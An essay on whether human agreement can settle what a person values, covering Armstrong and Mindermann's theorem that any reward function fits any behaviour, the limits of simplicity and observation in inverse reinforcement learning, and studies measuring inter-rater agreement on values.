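# Whether agreement among human interpreters makes an attribution of values correct

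## Why can behaviour not settle what a person values?

An attribution of values is a claim about what a person wants or cares about, based on what the person does or says. A guest who takes a second helping seems to like the food. A colleague who stays late may care about the job, or may dread going home. Economists and computer scientists also make such attributions, using equations. An interpreter is any person or machine that makes them. Interpreters who watch the same person often agree, and it is an open question whether their agreement makes the attribution correct, is a possibly misleading sign that it is correct, or only makes it acceptable to act on. This question arises mainly because behaviour alone can't decide between rival attributions.

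*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields that study this problem formally. Econometricians and machine-learning researchers both take a record of a person's choices, assume the person was trying to maximise something, and infer what it was. The machine-learning version is called inverse reinforcement learning. It can work well. Researchers applied it to 110 million trips on Google Maps, estimated what drivers trade off when they choose a road, and produced recommendations that improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. They inferred drivers' preferences because simply copying their choices would not show which route would have served them better.

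A reward function formally specifies how much an agent values each action in each situation. A policy specifies what the agent would do in every situation. A planner is the process, with all its errors and biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. A decomposition of a policy π is a planner p and a reward function R that together produce the observed behaviour, so that p(R) = π.

### Ann and the cake

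Ann says she is dieting. She eats cake at lunch and refuses it at dinner. Most people who hear this will conclude that Ann wants to avoid cake and gave in once. The table lists this decomposition of her behaviour alongside three others. The numbers are the rewards of each action at each meal.

| Decomposition | Lunch: eat | Lunch: refuse | Dinner: eat | Dinner: refuse | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
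| Deliberate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Habitual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | eats at lunch and refuses at dinner, whatever the rewards |
| Lapsed dieter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | eats at lunch whatever the rewards, takes the highest reward at dinner |

Four different accounts of what Ann wants fit the same behaviour, eating cake at lunch and refusing it at dinner. Deliberate Ann wanted to do exactly what she did, so at both meals her choice scores 1 and the alternative scores 0. Perverse Ann wanted no cake at lunch and cake at dinner, but she always picks the worst action open to her, so her choice scores −1 at both meals. Habitual Ann wants nothing and follows a routine. The lapsed dieter wanted to refuse cake at both meals but gave in at lunch.

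Ann's remark about her diet does not show which explanation of her behaviour is correct, because speaking is also behaviour and each explanation can account for it. When she announces the diet at breakfast, deliberate Ann values saying it, perverse Ann would rather have kept quiet, habitual Ann says it by rote, and the lapsed dieter says it because it is true. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the same point about the data developers use to train AI systems. Someone who ranks one answer above another may do so out of deep commitment, on a whim, to conform, because they misunderstood the options, or to influence what the system does later.

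The differences matter to anyone trying to help Ann. Suppose a machine orders her meals and is meant to give her what she values. For deliberate Ann, it should order cake at lunch and none at dinner. For perverse Ann, it should do the reverse. For the lapsed dieter, it should order no cake at either meal, and for habitual Ann, it makes no difference what it orders.

### Any values fit any behaviour

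The table is a small case of a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores its input and always outputs the policy, whatever the reward function. In the same way, the habitual planner has Ann eating at lunch and refusing at dinner whatever numbers are in her row. Likewise, if a planner can produce the policy, some reward function makes it do so.

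More data about a person's behaviour would not settle what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an interpreter who knows the person's policy and environment perfectly, and so could predict everything the person will do. Many different reward functions would still fit what that interpreter knows.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* also gives a lower bound on a helper's worst-case regret, taken from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on agents with corrupted reward signals. Regret is the gap between the value that the best policy would have earned under the person's reward function and the value that the helper's policy earns. Whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could incur under any reward function. A helper who knows nothing about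 the planner can't rule that reward function out. Results like this are called "no free lunch" results, because they show that without assumptions about the problem, no method is guaranteed to do well at it. One NeurIPS referee saw little new in this half of the paper, since the planner plays the same part as the corruption did in Everitt's work, and advised more emphasis on the half about simplicity.

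### Simplicity does not pick out the sensible answer

The advice was sound, because there is an obvious reply to the theorem. Absurd planners fit the facts, but so do absurd theories in every science, and scientists reject those by preferring the simpler theory. Perhaps perverse Ann and habitual Ann are also just bad explanations.

Testing the reply requires a measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. They find that the absurd decompositions are about as simple as a decomposition can be. They single out three, which they call degenerate, and each version of Ann is a simple example of one. Deliberate Ann corresponds to a greedy planner with a reward for doing whatever the policy does, perverse Ann to the same pair with both halves negated, and habitual Ann to a planner that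 is indifferent to its reward function, which is zero.

One short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward function") recovers the policy from any decomposition, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair is just the policy with a short addition. We can describe habitual Ann by stating what Ann does and adding "regardless", and deliberate Ann by stating what Ann does and awarding a point for it. The addition takes a small, fixed number of symbols, so the degenerate pairs are at most a constant number of symbols longer than the simplest decomposition.

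A second result uses the negative of a planner, which treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed. Pairing a negated planner with a negated reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the two reversals cancel. The lapsed dieter therefore has a twin who values refusing at −1 at both meals, would rather have had cake both times, and picks the worst action at dinner. Describing the twin takes two extra minus signs, so a preference for simplicity gives almost no help in telling the two women apart, although they want opposite things.

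Armstrong and Mindermann consider several possible repairs in an appendix. Even when a program's running time is counted as well as its length, the degenerate pairs still have low complexity if the way the planner reads its input is chosen carefully. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone, or of the planner alone, does not help, since each degenerate pair has one trivial half and puts all the complexity in the other. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as one in which Ann eats by habit at lunch and values her own refusal at dinner.

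All of this depends on using a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the lapsed-dieter decomposition and every other decomposition takes a page to write. Armstrong and Mindermann explicitly require that the basic operations, such as negating a pair or wrapping a policy, have short programs. Ordinary languages seem to meet this condition, though there is no settled definition of a "reasonable" language in general.

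Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the decomposition most people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they call the arguments for this mostly qualitative. The best of these arguments is that a sensible decomposition has to specify which actions were mistakes. The lapsed dieter's row specifies which of the two meals was the mistake. The other rows don't need to, because deliberate and habitual Ann make no mistakes and perverse Ann makes only mistakes. For a real person the list of mistakes would be enormous. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they were willing to pay for goods, and more for chocolate than for wine. A decomposition that counts this as a bias has to specify its size for each product and each person. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that judgements of what is rational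 vary between cultures and even within one person, so any particular decomposition carries information about whoever drew it up. Finally, they observe that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for deriving preferences from behaviour for a very long time and have not found one. This last argument is weak, because a failed search is evidence that a rule is hard to find, and a short rule can also be hard to find.

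The first argument also has a gap. It establishes that the sensible decomposition is complex, but human behaviour is itself very complex, so the decomposition should be compared with the shortest program that generates that behaviour. If Ann's behaviour comes from wants and weaknesses, the shortest program might use them to generate it, and the sensible decomposition would then be at or near the minimum complexity. The proofs don't exclude this, because they show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum but don't identify what is at the minimum. The referee who doubted the paper's novelty also complained that the submitted version assumed, without justification, that the sensible decomposition contains a good deal of information beyond the policy, and was persuaded only by the reply.

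Still, it would help little if the conjecture turned out false. The sensible decomposition would then be the simplest by a few symbols at most. The complexities that two languages assign to the same object can differ by more than that, so which decomposition is simplest might depend on the language. The decomposition with the reversed wants would also still be almost as simple as the sensible one.

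### Why more observation does not help

In most inquiries, we choose between competing explanations by collecting more evidence. Bayes' rule explains why this fails for Ann. It says that the odds between two explanations after seeing some evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence under the first explanation and divided by its probability under the second.

P(lapsed | acts) / P(habitual | acts) = P(lapsed) / P(habitual) × P(acts | lapsed) / P(acts | habitual)

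Both explanations predict Ann's acts with certainty, so the last fraction is 1. An interpreter who thought the lapsed dieter explanation was three times as likely as the creature of habit explanation before the cake arrived should still think it three times as likely afterwards, and also after a thousand more meals for which both explanations predict the same acts.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a companion essay to the paper, calls such explanations "prediction-identical" and compares them with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour general relativity over the angels, but the choice makes no practical difference, since an engineer who believes in the angels will build the same satellite. Choosing between explanations of a person's values can make a practical difference. A commenter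 on the essay gave two examples. One can suppose that a man who drinks coffee every morning doesn't really want it and is making a mistake, or that a man who has never touched heroin is making a mistake, because he would take it eagerly once he had tried it. Each explanation can fit everything the man does, and a machine that believed the second would act on it.

Watching Ann for longer can rule out particular pairs of planner and reward function, but it can never rule out a reward function altogether. Suppose she refuses cake at Sunday lunch. That rules out the planner that always eats at lunch, but her behaviour still fits a dieter who gives in only on weekdays, or a habit with a Sunday exception. By the theorem, every reward function can be paired with a planner that fits whatever she does next.

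A milder ambiguity remains even when the interpreter assumes that the person is rational. Inverse reinforcement learning commonly assumes "noisy" rationality, on which people choose an action with a probability that rises with its value. Rawat and Rust point out that one can then always take the logarithm of the observed frequencies and call the result a reward function. If Ann refuses cake at nine dinners out of ten, refusing gets a reward of ln 0.9, about −0.11, and eating gets ln 0.1, about −2.30. A noisily rational planner with those rewards also refuses nine times in ten, so the reward function fits perfectly, but it only restates her frequencies. More generally, adding a bonus for entering each situation and subtracting the same bonus for leaving it does not change behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that behaviour in one environment,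 however rich the data, determines the rewards for actions only up to adjustments of this kind.

This milder ambiguity can be resolved. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing the same agent in two environments whose actions have sufficiently different consequences determines the rewards up to a constant. But the proof assumes rationality, and without that assumption a second environment only adds behaviour that the planner must account for. Even a small departure from the assumed model can bias the result. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, the recovered reward inherits the demonstrator's shortfall, and no number of further demonstrations removes this bias.

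In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes a toy agent whose values cannot be settled even by knowing its full program. The agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another. One interpretation is that it values the first button and the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. Another is that it valued the second button all along and the switch set it free. A third is that the switch changes what it likes. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann are a little more hopeful, suggesting that the inner workings of a decision may reveal its aim if one knows what the parts stand for, which would be a different kind of check from watching behaviour.

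### Normative assumption, consensus, accuracy

Yet people do judge what others want, and their judgements often coincide. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. They call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about values or rationality that an interpreter needs in order to choose among decompositions but cannot learn from observation. In Ann's case, interpreters assume that people who announce a diet usually mean it, that hardly anyone aims at the worst outcome, and that cake within reach is the sort of thing people give in to.

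Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of David Hume's observation that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". The comparison is loose, because on most views what Ann wants is a fact about Ann, not about what ought to be. In both cases, though, the premises are of one kind and the conclusion is of another, so reaching the conclusion requires a further assumption that connects them.

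Every working method has such a bridge, whether or not its designers state it. The assumption of noisy rationality is one. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is far more optimistic than Armstrong and Mindermann, holding that human values have a rational structure from which a machine could infer values that nobody has yet expressed. But the inference assumes instrumental rationality, meaning that people act in ways that serve what they value, and Ann's lunch is the sort of case where that is in doubt. *The Specification Trap* goes further and treats even the idea that values take the form of a utility function as a normative commitment.

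A machine might do without the assumption by learning the planner as well. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports an attempt at this, using simulated demonstrators with five types of bias. Algorithms that learned a model of the demonstrator recovered better rewards overall than algorithms that assumed either perfect or noisy rationality. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that early work on learning the planner still relies on assumptions, for instance that the planner is close to noisily rational. The researchers who ran the simulation had also written the reward function themselves, so they could look up the right answer, which no interpreter of Ann can do.

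People disagree about how many normative assumptions are needed to infer a person's values from behaviour. A commenter on Armstrong's essay thought a few obvious ones might be enough. He argued that because he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than stab himself, we can reject the theory that he always acts against his wishes. Armstrong agreed that any given absurd theory is easy to rule out, but replied that countless others remain, many of them simpler than the sensible answer, and that ruling them all out amounts to writing in the sensible answer by hand. Neither has produced a list of assumptions that would settle the dispute. In any case, the sandwich counts against the absurd theory only if one already assumes that people would rather eat than stab themselves.

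Agreement among human interpreters is one candidate for the missing assumption, and judging it requires distinguishing consensus from accuracy. Consensus is agreement among interpreters about the same person. If Ann's sister, her doctor and a stranger at the next table all say that she wants to diet and slipped at lunch, consensus about Ann is high. Accuracy is the agreement of an attribution with a criterion other than the interpreters' own verdicts. The three interpreters can agree without being accurate, since people who share a normative assumption will tend to agree whether or not it is true.

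Armstrong and Mindermann use two standards for the right decomposition. In their abstract, they say that simplicity cannot single out the "true" decomposition. When they argue for the conjecture, they refer instead to the "reasonable" one, meaning the one compatible with human judgements about rationality. The two may be the same for the lapsed dieter, but a decomposition that is "reasonable" in this sense only has to match what human interpreters would say, whereas a "true" one has to be accurate.

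## Why take agreement among people as the standard?

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that any values fit any behaviour, is also the main advocate of using human agreement to choose among them. In *Humans interpreting humans*, he lists three statements that he expects most people to accept: somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you; somebody who is drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans; and somebody close to you who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. The attacker, the drunk and the friend would mostly accept these statements too. People agree on them without scanning anyone's brain, even though the theorem seems to rule out inferring what people want from what they do. Armstrong's explanation for this agreement, and his use of it in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, amount to an argument in four steps.

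1. Behaviour does not determine values.
2. People still read one another in similar ways, and their readings of others resemble the readings those others give of themselves.
3. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond behaviour. Armstrong traces these to common mental machinery, which people apply both to others and to themselves.
4. Researchers can extract these assumptions and give them to a machine, which can then learn the values of any particular person.

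An assumption about Ann's planner alone can change what an interpreter concludes she wants. Suppose Ann had two glasses of wine before she ate the cake at lunch, and she refused cake at dinner. An interpreter who thinks that drink makes people worse at sticking to plans will discount the lunch and give more weight to the dinner.

### Do people read one another alike?

Armstrong's examples make the agreement look stronger than it is. A commenter on *Is my result wrong*, another of his essays, objected that people overrate their ability to guess what others want, and settle for verdicts like "he just wants money". Armstrong granted this, but replied that people still agree far more than random agents would. Behaviour fits so many decompositions that interpreters who picked at random would almost never agree, so people could agree far more often than that and still disagree about a great deal.

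The angry man is also an easy case because people may agree only on the word "angry". A reader of *Humans interpreting humans* pointed out that an outsider who knew only that the man was angry could not tell whether this was a friend's passing tantrum, a resolve to kill, a joke or a piece of theatre. A machine must distinguish between these to decide how to treat the man.

Armstrong accepts that agreement among people has limits. In *Is my result wrong*, he expects human readings to work only in typical situations, and he counts *Star Trek* as more typical than seventh-century China because most of the show's aliens are slight variants of modern people. He also cites the psychologist Joan Miller, who found in 1984 that Americans tended to explain behaviour by the person's character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances.

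### Does agreement show that people share assumptions?

When people agree on an attribution of values, the theorem supports the inference that something they share led them to it. Suppose Ann's sister, her doctor and a stranger each conclude, without consulting one another, that she is a lapsed dieter. Her behaviour fits countless other decompositions and simplicity does not favour this one, so their agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence if nothing they shared had led them to it. Armstrong and Mindermann reason in the same way, since their theorem applies to human interpreters as well as to machines.

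But the inference doesn't identify the assumptions, because many sets of assumptions fit the same verdicts, much as many sets of wants fit the same behaviour. Ann's sister may assume that people mean what they announce, and her doctor may assume that people want to be healthy. Both will conclude that Ann wants to avoid cake, but they would disagree if she announced that she was taking up smoking.

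The theorem also doesn't show where the assumptions come from. Armstrong's explanation is that natural selection tends to produce simple solutions, so different people have the same equipment for judging one another and use it on themselves as well. This is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence for it, and a shared upbringing could also produce agreement. Miller's comparison suggests that upbringing is at least part of the explanation. If everyone inherits the assumptions, Ann and people in distant cultures have them too. But if people learn them from those around them, a machine that acquired them in one place might misread people in another.

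Armstrong also puts his explanation in symbols. E_H is the "empathy module" of a person H, meaning whatever H uses to estimate what people want. The record of another person K's outward behaviour in typical circumstances is h_K, and ȟ_K is K's internal history, which includes deliberations that nobody else can see. His claim is that

E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K)

In words, two observers H and J reach roughly the same reading of K, and K reaches roughly the same reading of herself. K's agreement carries more weight than another observer's because she has evidence that the observers lack. Ann, for example, knows whether she ate the cake happily or with dismay. But K interprets this private evidence with the same kind of module as everyone else, so if the module errs in the same direction in everyone, her reading can contain the same error. Armstrong concludes that observers have approximate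 access to K's internal models, but this follows only if K's reading of herself is faithful to those models.

### Does sharing an assumption make it correct?

The theorem doesn't show that shared assumptions are correct. It shows that interpreters need some assumption, whether good or bad. If everyone assumed that people always aim at the worst outcome, they would agree about Ann just as closely, and would conclude that she wanted cake at dinner. For a real example, Armstrong (2019) suggests in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that people created gods by applying their empathy machinery to the weather. A community could agree that Thor is angry, using the same machinery they use to judge that the red-faced man is angry, although a thunderstorm has no wants.

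People's readings of one another, unlike their readings of thunderstorms, tend to lead to good predictions, but this success does not favour the wants they attribute over rival decompositions that predict the same behaviour. Armstrong argues that the success is to be expected, because the equipment for reading wants and the equipment for predicting behaviour evolved together. Evolution may have favoured people who could foresee what their neighbours would do, but a true reading and a false one that predict the same acts would have served them equally well.

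A better argument for accuracy starts from Armstrong's suggestion that people judge others with the same mental machinery they use to judge themselves. Ann's sister can ask what she herself would have wanted if she had announced a diet and then eaten cake. If Ann's mind works like hers, and she is right about herself, her answer will probably be right about Ann. But this argument relies on the sister's resemblance to Ann. She and the doctor would agree because each resembles Ann, and their agreement would add little to the case.

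Armstrong assumes only that if H and G are human, H's models of G's preferences and rationality are "informative" of what G's preferences and rationality are. A thermometer whose reading falls when the temperature rises is informative, because anyone who knows about the error can correct for it. Taken literally, the assumption would therefore hold even if people always took one another's wants to be the opposite of what they are. Armstrong evidently means that people's judgments of one another point in roughly the right direction, but this is a further assumption, and widespread agreement does not establish it.

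The standard in his paper with Mindermann doesn't help here, because it assumes what needs testing. A decomposition counts as "reasonable" if it fits human judgements, so the readings that people agree on are reasonable almost by definition. This doesn't weaken the paper's argument about simplicity, but the standard can't show that those readings are true. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* likewise claims that no simple definition can separate a bias from a preference unless it connects with human judgement.

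### Can a machine acquire the assumptions?

In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a commenter asked why learning how people infer one another's values should be easier than learning the values themselves. Armstrong answered that learning one person's values teaches a researcher nothing about anyone else's, whereas the method of inference works for everybody. The commenter replied that this saves work but doesn't make the problem easier in principle, because how people infer preferences is as hard to identify as the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed that it is no easier, but did not think it impossible to solve.

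Armstrong's proposed solution is to look inside the interpreter. In his example, a poker player, Alice, calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob and expect to lose. Armstrong imagines two programs she could be running. One estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner, and both make her call in this hand. Someone who could read the program would know which description fits Alice, but they would first have to know that the part labelled "card estimate" really estimates the cards.

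Brains have no such labels. The commenter pointed out that when I think about you, my brain holds a small model of you that includes your likes and dislikes, and someone has to decide that those are not mine. Armstrong admitted that his appeal to neuroscience was mostly science fiction for now. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a pessimistic scenario in which the part of the mind that interprets other people is entangled with the rest of the brain, and we can find it only if we already know how people interpret one another.

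In a comment on the same essay, Sammy Martin suggested instead comparing what people do with what they approve of. Ann eats the cake at lunch but might not approve of having eaten it. If her wants stay the same, any difference between what she does and what she approves of must come from bias. This could reduce the number of assumptions a machine needs, but it would still have to assume that wants stay fixed while biases vary. Any bias that affects acts and approvals alike would mislead it.

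Meanwhile, programmers pass on their assumptions without extracting them. In Armstrong's example, programmers build a clickbait detector by collecting examples, training a network on them and adjusting it until the results look decent. Clickbait is an article that people will probably click on but would not really want to read, so the programmers are judging what other people want when they choose examples and assess results. Armstrong doesn't object, as long as they realise that they are putting in their own judgements and not just fixing bugs. He expects such systems to do badly in unfamiliar situations. When a commenter asked how he knew, he offered an analogy with chess masters, who did not find it easy to program chess, and agreed that experiments would be good.

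### Doorknobs and goals

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes questioned whether interpreters need special machinery at all, in a comment on a post by Armstrong about why people attribute motives to the wind and the stock market. He argued that one can learn what "motivation" means the same way one learns what "doorknob" means, by seeing ten central examples, finding what they have in common and attaching the word to it. One example might be that a person in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do X. Both words have edge cases, where people can only ask what the question means. Byrnes thought that even aliens with quite different drives could learn a similar concept from such examples and plenty of unlabelled film of human life, provided they kept well away from the edge cases.

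Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, however loose the category, whereas goals are interpretations that people put on agents. Someone who knew every physical fact about the universe could still interpret the same agent in two very different ways. Byrnes answered with a story about a new factory worker who shadows a colleague. From time to time the colleague says that the Big Machine is "flooping" and whacks it. Nobody defines the word, but the new worker notices that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise and has a loose belt and a gear out of place. Byrnes said that labelled examples of "wants to take a walk" and "wants to braid their hair" would similarly teach the aliens, eventually, what "want" means. The more examples they had, the less it would matter how they generalised, and with enough of them they could look up the answer.

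Byrnes explains how a learner could acquire the concept that people use, but not what makes people's labels right. Whoever labels Ann's lunch as a lapse has already chosen a decomposition, and a learner that reproduces the label adds no evidence that the decomposition is correct. *Normative assumptions* contains a similar objection to training a machine on a database of statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths, since this still relies on asking people, now about the statements.

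A few examples may not even be enough to teach the concept. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, they let the machine make sense of everything else people have written about preferences. In his pessimistic one, the machine's categories stop matching the human ones soon after it has no more labeled examples. He takes the pessimistic scenario seriously mainly because anchoring is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias, although people call all three biases. If he is right, "bias" is a much harder concept to learn from examples than "doorknob".

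Armstrong's reply to Byrnes also has problems. A list of every physical fact would not mention doorknobs either, so it is not enough to say that goals require interpretation. A commenter on *Is my result wrong* made a similar point about the files on a hard disk. One could simulate every particle in a computer without the concept of a file, and could conclude that computers have no files by replacing "values" with "files" in Armstrong's proof. The analogy is imperfect because a computer's operating system determines how to read the disk, and it is unclear whether anything in a brain does the same for wants.

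Armstrong also describes some interpretations as errors, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that goals are only interpretations. In the exchange with Byrnes, he says that people make an error when they see an out-group as acting in concert and often as explicitly evil. Observation can show that the members of a group don't act in concert. But Armstrong doesn't explain what makes "evil" the wrong interpretation if there is no fact about what the members want, especially when everyone outside the group shares that interpretation.

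### Three ways to understand the standard

Armstrong's statements suggest different answers about what agreement achieves. When he calls people's models of one another "informative", he treats agreement as evidence. In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he goes further, writing that human values "don't exist in the world" and that the parameters people use to model one another are part of the definition of values. In his 2019 essay, he describes having preferences as an interpretation we choose for a purpose, in this case to satisfy them. He thinks that assuming something because it matches our intuitions differs only in emphasis from believing it true for that reason, and that the difference isn't worth pursuing. But the difference matters when an agreed reading is later questioned, because people can admit they were wrong about it only if they believed it true rather than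 making it true by definition.

On the constitutive reading, agreement makes an attribution correct. If Ann's sister, her doctor and the stranger all interpret her as wanting to avoid cake, their agreement makes it true that she does, and there is no further fact for them to get wrong. A case in which everyone agreed but was wrong would refute this reading. Suppose they all agree on Monday that Ann wants to diet. On Tuesday she tells them that she announced the diet only to please her sister, and they all believe her. They would say they had been wrong on Monday, not that her wants had changed overnight. If they are right to say so, their agreement on Monday did not make the attribution correct.

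Someone who holds the constitutive reading could answer that the standard is the agreement people would reach with full information and plenty of time to think. The commenter who pressed Armstrong on *Figuring out what Alice wants* offered a similar definition, that a person's values are whatever that person would conclude they were after long reflection. The commenter added that he could not use this definition while he was still reflecting. This answer also no longer relies on the agreement people actually show, which is all that Armstrong's examples illustrate.

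The evidential reading treats agreement as a sign that can mislead. That the three interpreters agree makes it more probable that Ann is a lapsed dieter, but she may still have wanted exactly what she ate. To refute this reading, one would have to show that people agree just as often when they are wrong as when they are right, so that

P(agree | right) = P(agree | wrong)

and the odds on their verdict stay the same after one learns that they agree. Testing this requires cases where someone knows the right answer by other means, and behaviour alone can't provide them. The reading would also fail if Armstrong is right that preferences are not facts about the world, because there would then be nothing for agreement to be evidence of.

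On the practical reading, it is acceptable to act on an agreed attribution whether or not it is true. The machine that orders Ann's meals leaves out the cake because nearly everyone, probably including Ann, would think this a sensible way to treat someone who says she is dieting. This reading could be right even if, as the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner holds, people have no true values for a machine to find. It would be wrong if acting on agreed attributions were worse for people than an available alternative, such as asking Ann at every meal. Judging that would require a measure that doesn't come from the same interpreters. Ann's complaints are an obvious candidate, but someone has to interpret those too.

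Whether it is acceptable to act on an agreed reading also depends on who is acting. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong recommends that people keep trusting their gut about one another, but thinks his theorem matters more for anyone programming an AI powerful enough to transform the human world. If a friend misreads Ann and orders the wrong dessert, she can send it back. A powerful AI could act on the same misreading everywhere at once, and in situations so unfamiliar that people's readings of one another are no longer reliable.

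## How far do people agree in reading each other's values?

The case for using human agreement as a standard depends on people agreeing. Armstrong and Mindermann write that people's assessments of one another's irrationality "often" agree, but give no figure. Psychologists and computational linguists have collected figures, though mostly on related questions, such as what a friend values in general or which value a piece of text expresses. Their results range from strong agreement to very little, partly because people differ more about some things than others, and partly because of how researchers measure agreement.

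### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two interpreters give the same verdict. Suppose Ann's sister and her doctor each hear about 100 people who announced a diet and then ate cake. For each person, each of them says whether eating the cake was a mistake or what the person really wanted.

| | Doctor: mistake | Doctor: wanted it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
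| Sister: mistake | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Sister: wanted it | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree about 92 people out of 100, which sounds impressive. But each of them says "mistake" 95 times, and two people who did that at random would agree almost as often. Both would say "mistake" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of cases and "wanted it" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent, so they would agree 90.5 per cent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the interpreters actually fill:

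κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

Kappa is 1 when two interpreters agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The sister and the doctor score only 0.16 because they rarely agree on the exceptions. Between them they identified nine people as wanting the cake, but they agreed on only one. If each had said "mistake" 50 times instead, the same 92 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

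A low kappa does not refute Armstrong's inference that people share assumptions. The sister and the doctor clearly share the assumption that a dieter who eats cake has slipped. Kappa counts agreement due to this shared default as chance, and measures only whether they agree on when to depart from it. Raw agreement and kappa both matter to someone building a machine, because a machine that learned only the default would match either interpreter 95 per cent of the time but would treat every dieter alike.

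The two measures can rank the same judgements differently. For *MAVEN* (2026), a system for evaluating the societal values in images and text, eight annotators scored 600 items on several dimensions. They gave exactly the same score more often for democracy (95.5 per cent) than for development (88.6 per cent). But Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was slightly higher for development, at 0.878 against 0.850. Many of the items probably had little to do with democracy, which would make one score a safe guess.

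When interpreters rate people on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation instead. It is 1 when one interpreter's ratings rise exactly in step with the other's and 0 when there is no such tendency. A correlation ignores differences in level, so if the sister always rated people's concern for health two points higher than the doctor did, their correlation would still be 1.

### People who know each other well

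Armstrong claims that an observer's reading of a person resembles the person's reading of herself. Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, tested a similar claim by comparing people's reports of their own values with ratings by others who knew them well. The median correlation was 0.47 for four broad values and 0.50 for six values specific to the culture. It was 0.51 for the Big Five, the standard personality dimensions such as extraversion. So friends and relatives seem to judge values about as well as they judge personality.

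If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.47 means that a person and her friend will place her on the same side of the average about 66 times in 100, compared with 50 by guessing. Some of the disagreement arises because people answer the same questionnaire slightly differently on different days. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.7, for example, 0.47 becomes 0.67. After this correction, Dobewall and colleagues report median correlations above 0.65, which would mean that the person and her friend place her on the same side of the average about 73 times in 100.

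Dobewall and colleagues conclude that people can judge the values of those they know well with "remarkable accuracy". But they measured consensus, because a self-report is itself an interpretation of the person's values. The friend's rating may also depend on that interpretation. If Ann has told her sister for years that health matters to her, both will draw on those remarks when they fill in the questionnaire about Ann. The correction removes only random error, so it doesn't remove this dependence.

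The questionnaires also test a less demanding kind of agreement than Armstrong needs. Ann and her sister could agree perfectly that Ann values both health and pleasure, and that she puts health first, but still disagree about whether the cake at lunch was a lapse or a deliberate treat.

### Strangers who read a text

Researchers who ask people to label the values in a text mostly use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes security, tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people close to you) and universalism (the welfare of everyone and of nature). For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues had twelve annotators label 1,000 short Russian texts. Two of them read each text separately and chose the one value it expressed most clearly. Two language models had already assigned each text a reference label.

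At least one of the two annotators chose the reference label for 95.0 per cent of the texts. This figure is a poor measure of agreement between people, because it includes 339 texts for which the other annotator chose a different label. Individual choices matched the reference label 78.1 per cent of the time. The two annotators chose the same label for only 62.4 per cent of the texts (kappa = 0.582).

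Even the figure of 62.4 per cent may overstate agreement. Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts that both models had labelled the same way, about a third of those both had processed, and then took the hundred highest-scoring texts for each value. This probably removed most of the ambiguous texts before any annotator saw them. On the other hand, the annotators had to choose a single value, so two people who both saw benevolence and universalism in a text would count as disagreeing if they ranked the two differently.

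Agreement was much lower on ordinary social media posts. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate 5,211 posts from X on a finer list of 19 values, from 0 to 6. The raters first had to complete a training exercise and pass a short test. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two raters' scores ordered the 19 values for the same post, averaged only 0.201. Comparing each rater with the average of the others raised it to 0.260.

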